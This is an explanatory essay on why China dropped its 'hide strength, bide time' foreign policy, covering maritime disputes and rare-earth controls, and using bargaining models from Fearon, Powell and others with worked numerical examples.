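The "core interest" story came from one anonymous American official, who told *The New York Times* that Chinese officials had put the South China Sea on a par with Taiwan and Tibet. At least 36 percent of later American coverage relied on the article. Jeffrey Bader, one of the two American officials at the meeting, later wrote that nobody had said this. A senior Chinese official told Johnston that the Foreign Ministry could not publicly deny the story, because a denial would look soft and might prevent China from making the claim one day.

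Johnston also doubts that China cut off exports of rare earths to Japan during the trawler dispute. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products, and China produced nearly all of the world's supply. Johnston checked Japanese customs data for six categories of rare earths at the four main ports, a total of 24 figures a month. A government embargo should have pushed almost all of them down, but 46 percent rose from August to September. October is the better test because the embargo reportedly began only on 21 September, and even then 17 percent rose. He concludes that if China's leaders did order an embargo, it was very uneven.

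He thinks commentators had also forgotten how China used to behave. China's missile tests in 1995–96 were far more threatening than anything it did in 2010. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, the government let students pelt the American embassy with rocks. In 2001 it held the crew of an American surveillance plane for more than a week to extract an apology. The *People's Daily* also mentioned sovereignty less often in 2010 than after those crises.

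Dingding Chen and Xiaoyu Pu (2014), in *Debating China's Assertiveness*, reply that Johnston's definition is too narrow. It does seem to miss cases such as a government sending more ships to a disputed reef without threatening anyone aloud. An article from the Rising Powers Initiative finds China much more willing to use threats and displays of force off its coasts. But Johnston accepts that China took a harder line in the South China Sea, and he says that its response to Japan over the Senkakus in 2012 would meet even his definition. He and his critics therefore agree that China's behaviour changed at sea, and disagree mainly about whether this was part of a wider change.

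### Conduct after 2010

In April 2012 the crew of a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 220 kilometres west of the main Philippine island. Chinese patrol ships blocked the arrest, and the standoff that followed lasted about two months. The Philippine ships left in June because Manila believed both sides had agreed to withdraw. China kept its ships there and has controlled access to the shoal ever since.

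That September the Japanese government bought three of the Senkakus from a private owner. China responded by declaring baselines around the islands, a step it had avoided in 1996, and by sending regular patrols into their territorial waters. It still didn't try to take the islands. China continued to postpone the question of ownership, as Deng had, but it began to challenge Japan's control of the islands.

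Chinese dredgers began building artificial islands in the Spratlys in late 2013. Within about two years they had added roughly 13 square kilometres of land to seven reefs, and China had begun runways on three of them. One was Mischief Reef, where the Philippines had found a few huts on stilts in 1995. In July 2016 an arbitral tribunal in The Hague rejected most of China's legal case in the South China Sea, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the ruling waste paper. Kawashima notes that in the same month Xi assured the American national security adviser that China had no intention of challenging the international order.

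The Belt and Road Initiative, which Xi launched in the autumn of 2013, was ambitious in a friendlier way. Chinese banks and companies financed and built ports, railways and power stations, first across Asia and then much further away. The initiative broke with the advice never to take the lead but still followed the advice to avoid quarrels. Kawashima thinks Xi emphasised economic cooperation because China could compete with the United States economically to some degree, but not yet militarily.

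The tone of Chinese diplomacy changed last. Around 2019, some Chinese diplomats began insulting foreign critics on social media, a style called "wolf warrior" diplomacy after a Chinese action film. In 2020, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. By March 2023, Johnson wrote in *How to Read Xi's Muscular Message on China's Global Role* that Beijing seemed to be signalling that it might restrain the wolf warrior style somewhat while still criticising countries it opposed. China's budget that year raised spending on diplomacy by 12.2 percent and on the army by 7.2 percent.

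In 2025 China openly restricted rare earth exports during a dispute, which Johnston had doubted it did in 2010. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, it required exporters to obtain licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Some car factories abroad soon ran short and stopped work. On 9 October China added five metals and claimed authority over certain goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and three weeks later the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April ones.

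China used the same kind of pressure on Japan in January 2026. Two months earlier, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae had said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and such a threat is a legal condition for using Japanese forces. China publicly announced a ban on exporting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japan's military and to anyone helping to strengthen it. These goods include the rare earths that require export licences.

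### Why China stopped keeping a low profile

The narrowing power gap, the most popular explanation, fits later years better than 2010. In 2009 and 2010 Chinese think tanks were still debating whether the United States was in decline, and Johnston found that the moderates were not obviously losing. He found no evidence that Hu, Xi and Dai Bingguo, who made the main foreign policy decisions, had accepted that a major shift in power had happened. In December 2010 the leadership authorised Dai's essay defending the low profile. By then, all but one of the disputes that supposedly showed China had abandoned it were over.

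Doshi's theory implies that China should become quieter if the United States widens its lead again, and recent years have provided a rough test. At market exchange rates, China's economy reached about three quarters of the size of America's in 2021, then fell back to about 63 percent in 2025. China did not become noticeably quieter. Doshi could reply that the fall was largely due to inflation and exchange rates, and that Chinese leaders consider factories, ships and American politics as well as output, but this would make his theory much harder to disprove.

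Nationalist opinion is another possible cause. Johnston cites surveys of Beijing residents in which the share with strongly anti-Japanese views rose from 41 percent in 2007 to 52 percent in 2009, while the share with strongly anti-American views stayed at 34 percent. He asks why leaders who face no elections would act on such feelings, and notes that censors shut down angry online forums during the trawler dispute. Still, the Foreign Ministry's silence about the "core interest" story suggests that officials worried about looking weak.

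The army also pushed for a harder line. In July 2010 General Ma Xiaotian told Hong Kong reporters that China "resolutely opposed" the American exercise in the Yellow Sea. The Foreign Ministry first responded mildly, then adopted his words two days later. Some officers also had a serious objection to deferral. They blamed Mao and Deng for shelving the island disputes, because other claimants had used the time to occupy reefs. But the officers had held such views for years. Their views could explain the timing of the policy shift only if the army had suddenly gained influence in 2010, and Johnston found no evidence that it had.

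Xi's own preferences explain the later changes better than the earlier ones. He dropped the phrase, built the islands and stayed in office long enough to see these policies through. But China took control of Scarborough Shoal five months before he became Party leader. He was already one of the three main decision-makers, so he may have influenced the move, though Hu still outranked him.

China had also become too big to be inconspicuous. It came to Copenhagen with the position it had held for almost twenty years, and its diplomats were unprepared when other governments singled it out as a major part of the problem. Its standard plea for calm in Korea likewise began to look like protection for the North, because people now expected China to act. Yan (2017), in *China Must Not Overplay its Strategic Hand*, argues that the low profile had worked while China was weak but became less effective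 once China had the world's second-largest economy and foreigners demanded that it take on more responsibility.

China's economy had become too large and visible to hide, but that doesn't explain why China stopped biding its time, since a country with such an economy can still avoid confrontation over disputed reefs. China most likely hardened its position at sea because it finally had enough patrol ships to enforce claims it had never given up, at a time when the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia were making legal moves of their own. Xi then went much further than Hu had in enforcing China's claims.

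### The argument among Chinese scholars

Few Chinese writers wanted to drop *taoguang yanghui* outright when foreigners began to notice a change. Swaine surveyed the debate in 2010 in *Perceptions of an Assertive China* and found that most writers thought the guidance would remain valid for the foreseeable future. Many wanted China to be more active on particular issues without taking the lead. A small minority wanted open confrontation. One of them was Liu Mingfu, an army officer who wrote in a book that China should build the world's strongest military and displace the United States. Other officers publicly disagreed with him.

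Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University made the best-known case for abandoning the guidance. In *From Keeping a Low Profile to Striving for Achievement*, Yan (2014) concludes that China's foreign relations had improved over the previous two years, although critics had predicted that an assertive policy would fail. He argues that keeping a low profile served economic goals, while *fenfa youwei* (striving for achievement) serves political ones. In his view, a rising state will inevitably compete with the established power, so it needs friends who trust it, and it wins their trust by protecting them. He therefore wanted China to give up its 1982 rule against alliances and to treat countries according to how friendly they were.

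Two years is a short time to judge by. Relations with a neighbour can also look good because the neighbour hasn't yet decided how to respond, and in early 2014 China had only just begun building its artificial islands. Yan himself counted Japan as a hostile country.

Qin Yaqing, then at the university that trains China's diplomats, replies to Yan in *Continuity through Change* (2014). He thinks Yan has turned two halves of one policy into opposites. In his view, Western thinkers since Hegel have tended to see opposites as in conflict until one prevails, while the Chinese tradition of *zhongyong*, the middle course, sees them as complementary. He therefore expects a Chinese government to adjust the balance between restraint and activity rather than switch from one to the other. He finds this pattern in speeches by Hu, Xi and their senior diplomats, with real changes mostly on issues touching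 core interests.

Qin's reading of the speeches is more convincing than his philosophical argument. Yan, who is also Chinese, sees a sharp break, and Qin concedes that a culture's habits of thought can hardly predict a specific policy. "Continuity through change" is so flexible that almost any conduct would fit it. But Qin was right that Chinese leaders had kept their large aims and much of their language. He also says that many or even most Chinese specialists rejected the idea of a fundamental change.

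By 2017 Yan still thought the change of 2012 to 2014 was right, but he worried that China would overreach. He warned that it was far weaker than the United States and should not act like a global superpower. He wanted it to concentrate on East Asia, gain some power, and then pause to consolidate. He compared the alternative to the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous attempt to industrialise in a few years.

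### Whether China moved too early

Xi argues that restraint would not have made China safer. In a February 2023 speech, he said history had shown that struggle brings real security, while weakness and concession bring insecurity. The Party published the speech almost two years later in *Comprehensively Advancing the Building of a Strong Country* (Xi, 2024). TIME's *China's Leaders Aren't Changing Course* (2025) takes the late publication as a sign that China's leaders had not changed their minds despite a property crash, falling prices, record youth unemployment and Trump's return. Deng gave much the same warning in 1989, but he also advised staying on friendly terms with rich countries.

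Xi also claims that his approach has produced results. In April 2025 he held another conference on neighbouring states and reaffirmed the friendly principles of 2013. According to CSIS's *Central Conference on Work Relating to the Periphery Held in Beijing*, he considered relations with the region to be at their strongest in modern times. This is plausible for Central Asia and much of mainland Southeast Asia, but hard to believe of Japan or the Philippines. In 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases, and in August 2025 a Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal.

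The rare-earth truce is better evidence for Xi's approach. China faced the highest American tariffs in generations and made Washington bargain, which it could not have done in 1995. Waiting another generation might not have helped much either, because China may be close to its peak. Its population has been shrinking since 2022, and Roctus and Dessein expect its demographic advantage to end around 2030.

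But China gained its control over rare earths while it kept a low profile, when few foreign governments minded depending on it, and using that control weakens it. After a reported embargo in 2010, which was patchy and may not have been real, Japan invested in an Australian supplier and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60. The open controls of 2025 will probably have a larger effect, though new mines and refineries take years to build.

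The case that China moved too early is strongest on advanced technology. When the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, China still depended on foreign companies for the best chips and the machines to make them. Ten more years of quiet buying and learning would have been worth far more than Scarborough Shoal. Washington might have imposed the restrictions anyway, since China's growth alone was enough to worry it. But Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, also had to agree to restrict sales, and Japan would have been harder to persuade without the previous decade of Chinese patrols around the Senkakus.

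## Why a growing state gains by postponing a settlement

China stood to gain a great deal from ten more years of quiet growth, but only if the United States allowed it. A state that sees a weaker rival catching up has a reason to act early, while it would still win. Political scientists have worked out when it will do so and when the rival can persuade it to wait, and both depend less on intentions than one might expect.

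### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should always be some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. In an influential 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the American political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why sensible governments may still fail to agree on one. Each may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and gain by misrepresenting them. Or they may agree about all the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

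The commitment problem is that a rising state cannot bind itself now to refrain from using the strength it will have later. It can promise to be satisfied with its present share forever, but once it is stronger, its threats will carry more weight and it will be able to get more. No court or police force can hold it to its word. Its rival can foresee this, so trust is especially hard when one side is growing.

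In Fearon's account, the established power fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not expect an invasion. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of power over the price of oil. The established power can have this fear without thinking its rival greedy or dishonest, because in Fearon's model both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid the losses of a war.

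This means that whether *taoguang yanghui* was sincere matters less than it seems. An American official could have fully believed Dai Bingguo's promise of 1,000 peaceful years and still worried about China's growth. The model assumes that the rising state wants more of whatever is in dispute, so a China with no interest in Taiwan or the Spratlys would not have posed this problem. But wanting better terms in its existing disputes would be enough, even if China did not seek hegemony.

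### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, such as the income from a disputed stretch of sea. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3 and a war tomorrow with probability 0.7. Each side would suffer a one-time loss of 0.1 from fighting, and the winner of a war today would take both prizes.

If the two states fight today, the rising state can expect a 0.3 share of a total of 2, less its costs, or 0.5. The established power can expect 1.3. Both would do better with a permanent split at today's odds, which would give the rising state 0.3 in each period, or 0.6 in total, and the established power 1.4.

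But the rising state can do better still by waiting. Tomorrow it could expect 0.6 from a war (0.7 minus the 0.1 lost by fighting), so the established power will have to give it 0.6 to keep the peace, leaving itself only 0.4. The established power therefore needs 0.9 today to do as well as it would by fighting today, and the rising state can give it that much. The rising state gets 0.1 today and 0.6 tomorrow, a total of 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it would get by settling now. The established power gets 1.3 instead of 1.4, so it would rather settle now.

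However, the declining state can't get a lasting settlement, even if the rising state signs one. The permanent split would give the rising state 0.3 tomorrow, when it could expect 0.6 from fighting, so it would demand new terms.

Now suppose the rising state's chance will be 0.9 tomorrow. It will then be able to insist on 0.8, leaving its rival 0.2. Even if the rising state concedes everything today, the established power gets only 1.2 in total, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from war, so it attacks. Both states would prefer the permanent split to war, including the rising state, which would get 0.6 from the split and expects only 0.5 from war. They fight anyway because both know that the rising state would not keep to the split.

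| Outcome | Rising state | Established power |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Permanent split at today's odds | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Concede 0.9 today, take 0.6 tomorrow (chance rises to 0.7) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Concede everything today, take 0.8 tomorrow (chance rises to 0.9) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

More generally, let *p* be the rising state's chance of winning today and *q* its chance tomorrow, and let *c* and *k* be the war costs of the rising state and the established power. In peace, the established power can get at most all of today's prize plus whatever is left tomorrow, or 1 + 1 − (*q* − *c*). War today gives it 2(1 − *p*) − *k*, so it prefers war when *q* − 2*p* > *c* + *k*. With the numbers above, this happens when *q* is greater than 0.8.

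A rising state can therefore delay a confrontation by making concessions now, but only if the expected shift in power is not too large. It can't concede more than what is in dispute today, and its promises of future concessions are credible only to the extent that it will still want to keep them once it is stronger.

Whether the established power attacks also depends on who does better in tomorrow's bargaining. The example assumes that the established power gives up no more than it must. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival only what the rival could win by fighting. The rising state would then take 0.8 tomorrow even if its chance of winning a war rose only to 0.7. The established power could get at most 1.2 in peace, so it would attack. A state that its rivals expect to bargain hard later is therefore in more danger while it is still weak, so even a calculating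 government has a reason to want a reputation for moderation.

### Slow growth and expensive wars

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common cause. In his version, the two states bargain indefinitely, and fighting breaks out when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the states save by not fighting. If both states are very patient and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in one period is enough. If the war would destroy a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

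The speed of a state's growth matters because the established power can always fight later. If the established power will be only slightly weaker next year, it loses little by waiting, and it can reason the same way next year. A state that grows slowly can therefore gain a lot of power without its rival ever reaching a point when attacking at once looks much better than waiting. At market exchange rates, China's economy gained on America's by an average of less than two percentage points a year between 1990 and 2025. Economic size is not the same as the chance of winning a war, but the United States never faced a year in which it had to act or lose its advantage.

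The cost of war probably protected China even more than the pace of its growth did. In the worked example, raising each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the dividing line to 1, so no increase in the rising state's strength could cause a war. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and a nuclear war would cost far more than anything at stake in the South China Sea is worth. The United States would have had very good reasons not to attack a more assertive China either, so it is hard to credit the low profile with keeping the peace.

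A government can also act preventively by restricting a rival's access to technology or markets. This does it much less harm than war, so it may be willing to act over a much smaller expected shift in power. The American chip controls of October 2022 fit this reasoning. They are also a weaker remedy than the war in the example, because they slow a rival's growth without settling anything. A rising state with nuclear weapons therefore has more to fear from economic restrictions than from military attack, and China's low profile was more useful for avoiding those restrictions.

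A rising state can also avoid an attack by limiting its own growth. Suppose the state in the earlier example, whose chance of winning was going to reach 0.9, gave up enough strength to reach only 0.8. It could then secure peace by conceding everything today, and it would get 0.7 tomorrow instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. Fearon sees something similar in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. China's delay in acquiring aircraft carriers could be an example of such restraint, if money was not the reason. Restraint works only if rivals can see it and believe it will last.

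Fearon's main historical case is 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon let it push much harder in the Balkans and perhaps break up Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint there would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a bolder policy whatever its leaders intended in 1914. He does not claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their worries about the future made them more willing to gamble that it would.

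Compromise can also be difficult when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. A government that gives up a mountain pass, for example, may find the next demand harder to resist. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, states still avoid war as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but bargaining can break down if a single piece of territory changes it sharply. Taiwan may be such a territory, since controlling it would make it easier for the Chinese navy to reach the open Pacific. If so, both governments would find it easier to leave the question alone than to settle part of it.

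### Edelstein's impatient powers

Established powers cooperate with growing rivals more often than one would expect from this logic, and sometimes help them grow. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the Georgetown scholar David Edelstein tries to explain why, describing both sides as facing "now-or-later dilemmas". In the 1920s Britain had to decide whether to constrain Germany at once or later, and Germany had to decide when to press its claims. Britain was preoccupied with its economy, the German foreign minister Gustav Stresemann was prepared to wait, and the two countries cooperated to a surprising degree. Stresemann died in 1929, before he could carry out whatever plans he had for a stronger Germany, and Hitler came to power less than four years later.

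In the worked example, a shift in power that made war certain between two patient states allows a deal if the established power is impatient. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will reach 0.9 and the established power values tomorrow half as much as today. War is then worth 0.95 to the established power (0.7 today, plus half of 0.7 tomorrow, minus 0.1). Peace is worth the same if the rising state concedes 0.85 today, because the 0.2 the established power expects tomorrow adds another 0.1. If the rising state is still patient, it gets 0.95 over the two periods, compared with 0.6 from a permanent split.

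Deferral therefore works best when the rising state thinks far ahead and its rival does not. According to Takshashila's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, an Indian commentary on Edelstein's book, Edelstein thinks leaders' time horizons often differ in this way. The commentary contrasts him with John Mearsheimer, an American scholar who blames American trade with China on naive hopes of changing China's behaviour. Edelstein thinks such cooperation is often pragmatic, because confronting a rival now brings an established power certain losses, while the danger it would prevent is distant and may never arrive.

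Edelstein (2019) applies the argument to China in a later article, *Competition with China and the Future of the Asian International Order*. He writes that the United States and China cooperated because Washington was concentrating on more immediate threats while Beijing was "biding its time" and expecting its best days to come. Then both governments' time horizons changed. China became more assertive in the South China Sea, which made Americans think harder about its long-term aims. Edelstein thought that cooperation might return if either government went back to its earlier outlook, but he saw no sign of it. He also expected nuclear weapons to keep any clashes limited.

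Edelstein's account only partly fits one of the most important American decisions, Congress's approval of permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000. This was before the attacks of September 2001, and the United States had fewer urgent threats to worry about than at almost any time since the 1930s, so distraction doesn't explain the vote very well. The prospect of immediate profit explains it better, and this is consistent with Edelstein's argument, since an impatient government will also overvalue present gains. The hope that trade would change China, which Edelstein plays down, could also explain the vote.

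In his Modern War Institute review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, the political scientist Albert Wolf praises the book but points out that it gives readers no way to measure a leader's time horizon. Without one, readers may infer that leaders were short-sighted because they cooperated, and then explain the cooperation by their short-sightedness. Wolf adds that the book assumes China will keep rising. If a rival may stall before it catches up, waiting may be a sensible bet for an established power.

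A rising state can also be impatient, which helps explain one of the harder cases in China's record, its generous treaty with Tajikistan. In the earlier example of a rise from 0.3 to 0.7, if the rising state gives tomorrow only half the weight of today, the permanent split is worth 0.45 to it and deferral only 0.4, so it would rather settle. This matches Fravel's explanation for the treaty, that China's leaders needed their neighbours' help at once.

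Growing states sometimes keep bargains that they could break. China has not reopened its border settlement with Tajikistan, although the model, in which a state always takes what it can get, implies that it should have done so by now. The mountains may not be worth the trouble, or China may care about its reputation with other neighbours, a concern that the two-period example leaves out.

### When hiding strength pays

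None of these calculations require the rising state to hide anything. The main benefit of hiding is surprise if a war starts.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) begins with a puzzle from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American forces from conquering North Korea, but it concealed the army that might have deterred them. Its troops marched along mountain roads and hid by day, and officers could shoot any man who moved when aircraft were overhead. In late November, the American command, which had more than 440,000 American and allied troops, believed it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", when there were over 300,000. The Americans launched an offensive on 24 November, and the Chinese counterattack defeated it.

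In Slantchev's model, a state makes a demand of a rival that does not know whether the state is strong or weak. The rival accepts or fights. Before fighting, it can mobilise more forces, which is worth doing only against a strong opponent. A strong state wants its rival to know that it is strong, so that the rival concedes more, but it also wants the rival to think it weak and come unprepared if they fight anyway. Sometimes its best choice is to make the same small demand as a weak state, accepting worse terms in peace in return for a better chance in a war.

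So a rival's failure to show its strength is poor evidence that it has none. But a state that hides its strength gives up the chance to deter. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Slantchev quotes, thought that if the Chinese had entered Korea early and conspicuously, the Americans might have been content to stop around Pyongyang.

Fearon describes a similar failure before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were nearly certain that they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. If the Russians had known how good the Japanese army was, they might have offered more. But they would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

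Concealment was useful in both wars because fighting began soon afterward. A government that hopes to avoid war for twenty years has much less use for surprise. It also needs its rival to know about any weapons it has bought for deterrence, such as China's mines and anti-ship missiles. If China had hidden too much, the United States might have taken a risk that it would have avoided with better information.

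### When suspicion starts the war

Concealment can also protect a military build-up that a rival would attack if it found out. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than economic growth. A government chooses whether to make such an investment, so a rival can try to deter it with threats.

Suppose the rise from 0.3 to 0.9 in the worked example comes from a secret weapons programme. Without the programme, the rising state's chance stays at 0.3 and the two states split each prize in proportion to those odds. If the established power can see everything, it can credibly threaten to attack as soon as work begins. The rising state then gets 0.5 if it builds and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it doesn't build and there is peace. Debs and Monteiro reach the same result for a fully visible investment, however large the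 shift in power it would produce.

If the established power can't see the weapons programme, the rising state is strongly tempted to build. It takes 0.3 today, reveals the weapons tomorrow and gets 0.8, for a total of 1.1. The established power doesn't attack today because it doesn't know about the programme, and tomorrow it would rather give way than fight. Concealment prevents a war here only because the established power suspects nothing.

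Once the established power suspects a programme, concealment is dangerous even for a state with nothing to hide. The established power expects 1.4 from peace if there is no programme and 0.9 if there is one. If it receives no extra concessions, it will prefer a war worth 1.3 as soon as it thinks the chance of a programme is above 20 percent. If its loss from war were only 0.005 instead of 0.1, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough.

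Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, part of a debate on a political science blog, that this is roughly what happened in Iraq. In their account, the American government expected an easy victory and feared a very large shift in the balance of power if Saddam Hussein acquired nuclear weapons. The attacks of September 2001 had made it less confident that it would get a warning in time. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq but could not give the United States the certainty it wanted. After the invasion, Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but it could have retaliated with a devastating conventional bombardment, and the United States did not attack it.

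David Lake, an American scholar of international relations, objects that this makes the decision look too reasonable. He thinks Washington deceived itself about the cost of the war and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes. Saddam misjudged American resolve and sent mixed signals because he was also trying to impress Iran and his enemies at home. Debs and Monteiro admit that their theory can't explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much. It does explain why a weak suspicion could be enough for war against Iraq when strong evidence was not enough for war against North Korea, but Lake's argument is needed to explain why the suspicion was so wrong.

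Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a small programme that could produce a sudden shift. The political scientist Jack Levy gives the examples of Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. China was once a possible target itself, as American officials discussed attacking its nuclear sites before its first test in October 1964. (*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for advanced AI, which might also produce a sudden shift.)

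China's growth after 1989 took decades, and foreigners could follow most of it in trade figures, satellite photographs and their own companies' accounts. China could not have hidden this growth, and secrecy would have made its rivals more nervous without making them much less well informed. It could still hide particular weapons and plans. Rivals had to guess what these were, and China's best-known foreign policy slogan, which recommended hiding its strength, gave them reason to be suspicious.

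## How Washington read China's restraint

American officials could see that China was keeping a low profile in the 1990s, but not whether it would continue to do so once it was strong. Its restraint gave them little evidence either way, because a weak state that is only biding its time behaves much like one that is content.

### What quiet behaviour reveals

Suppose an analyst in Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rising state is only waiting and a 70 percent chance that it is content. Suppose also that 90 percent of waiting states and 95 percent of contented states keep a low profile. Out of 1,000 rising states, 270 of the 300 waiting states and 665 of the 700 contented states would keep a low profile. About 29 percent of those 935 states are waiting, compared with the analyst's initial estimate of 30 percent, so the analyst has learned almost nothing from the rising state's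 low profile.

The analyst would learn more from a costly signal, an act that most states with hostile aims would avoid because it would set back their plans. Suppose the rising state accepts an inspected limit on its missiles, which 20 percent of waiting states and 80 percent of contented ones would accept. Then 60 of 300 waiting states and 560 of 700 contented ones accept, and the chance that this state is waiting falls to about 10 percent.

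| What the analyst sees | Waiting states that do this | Contented states that do this | Chance that the state is waiting (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low profile | 90% | 95% | 29% |
| No low profile | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| Accepts a costly limit | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Refuses it | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Accepts a limit that most contented states also find too risky | 20% | 30% | 22% |

The numbers are invented, but the imbalance in the first two rows is realistic. A rising state gains very little trust by keeping a low profile and loses a lot by dropping it. Long restraint is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a state that is waiting for a distant date has the same reason to stay quiet in the nineteenth year as in the first. Twenty quiet years would bring the estimate down to about 13 percent if each year were a separate test, but they are closer to one test than to twenty.

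Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. The usual example is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut his forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. A leader planning to attack the West would have been giving up the means to do it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) found strong support for Kydd's model in the laboratory experiments reported in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

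But Gorbachev led a declining state, and a rising state finds it harder to reassure others. Yoder (2026) gives three reasons in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. The first is that a rising state may be behaving well only because it is still weak. This is why Americans found China so hard to read in the early 2000s. It had done little to challenge the international order, but it would have had every reason to behave well even if it meant to challenge that order later.

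Second, honest states may also refuse costly signals. A government that cuts its forces to reassure one rival exposes itself to others, and China also had to consider India and Russia. If most contented states refuse a limit, accepting it is less informative, as the last row of the table shows, and refusing it reveals almost nothing.

Yoder's third reason is that a rival may not know which of its concerns a signal addresses. China might want the South China Sea for its resources, its military value, its shipping lanes or its place in China's national identity. Washington has much less to fear if the motive is resources or national identity, so China would benefit from claiming one of these whatever it really wanted.

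None of China's best-known concessions was much like the missile limit. China cut tariffs and opened industries to foreigners in order to join the World Trade Organization, but membership also made it richer, so a state that was biding its time would have joined too. China also gave up a large claim to land in Tajikistan, but that was little evidence of how it would treat the United States.

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, is more pessimistic than Yoder. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he argues that great powers can never be confident of each other's intentions. Governments can hide their plans or lie about them, other states can rarely tell from their weapons whether they mean to attack or defend, and their leaders change. The last point is the hardest to answer, because an honest signal from one government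 doesn't bind the next. Suppose a costly signal has lowered the chance that a state is biding its time to 10 percent, but in each decade a contented government has a one in five chance of giving way to an ambitious one. After 20 years, the chance of facing an ambitious government is about 42 percent.

Still, governments don't need certainty. In the earlier example of a secret weapons programme, the established power attacked once its suspicion passed 20 percent, so a signal that lowered suspicion from 29 to 10 percent would have prevented a war. Kydd and three other scholars responded to Rosato's argument in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). In a later book, Rosato argues that even Britain and the United States mistrusted each other during their reconciliation around 1900, but if so, the mistrust didn't stop them from reconciling.

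A worried rival can also make good behaviour more informative. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a policy of limited containment, short of war. If a rising state meets some opposition whatever it does, a waiting state gains less by pretending to be contented. If only half of waiting states then kept a low profile, and contented ones behaved as before, seeing a low profile would lower the estimated chance of a waiting state to 18 percent instead of 29. But contented states may resent containment and behave worse too.

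### The hopes behind engagement

For decades before 2017, American governments mostly followed a policy they called engagement, which meant trading with China, bringing it into international organisations and talking regularly to its leaders. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018), an article in a national security journal, describes the policy as based on the belief that international institutions could socialise a China under Communist rule.

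President Clinton made a bolder case in March 2000, while trying to persuade Congress to make normal trade relations with China permanent. He said China would import economic freedom along with American goods, and that people with the power to realise their dreams would demand a greater say. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 237 votes to 197.

If Clinton was right, China's intentions at the time mattered little, because trade would change its political system, and different leaders with different aims would be running the country by the time it was strong. Engagement was therefore partly a bet that the United States could make China content before it was able to do much harm. Jiang Zemin recognized this aim and warned his own officials about it.

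Michael Pillsbury, the former Pentagon official, recalls in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2016) that for years he shared the belief that American aid to a fragile China would help it become democratic and peaceful. In 1996, Chinese scholars told a delegation he belonged to that their country was in serious danger of collapse, and he later learned that other American visitors had heard the same story. He came to see this as deception, but the Party had faced a real threat to its rule in 1989, and the scholars may have meant what they said. In 1997 he watched a village election near the town of Dongguan in which candidates could not put up posters, hold public meetings or criticise any Party policy. The visit shook his belief that China was becoming a democracy.

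### Paal's two interpretations

Douglas Paal (2010), once the unofficial American representative in Taiwan, wrote in *China: Actions Belie Rhetoric* that Americans had two ways of understanding *taoguang yanghui*. In the generous interpretation, China should grow its economy and avoid making others afraid. In the sinister one, it should avoid alarming its neighbours until the right moment came to strike at them. Paal thought China's recent conduct at sea, in space and in cyberspace was strengthening the case for the sinister interpretation.

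He also saw an older pattern, in which China seized territory in the South China Sea just after a stronger power pulled back. China took the last of the Paracels after the United States agreed to leave the Vietnam War, reefs in the Spratlys in 1988 after Gorbachev announced a smaller Soviet role in the region, and Mischief Reef after the American navy left the Philippines.

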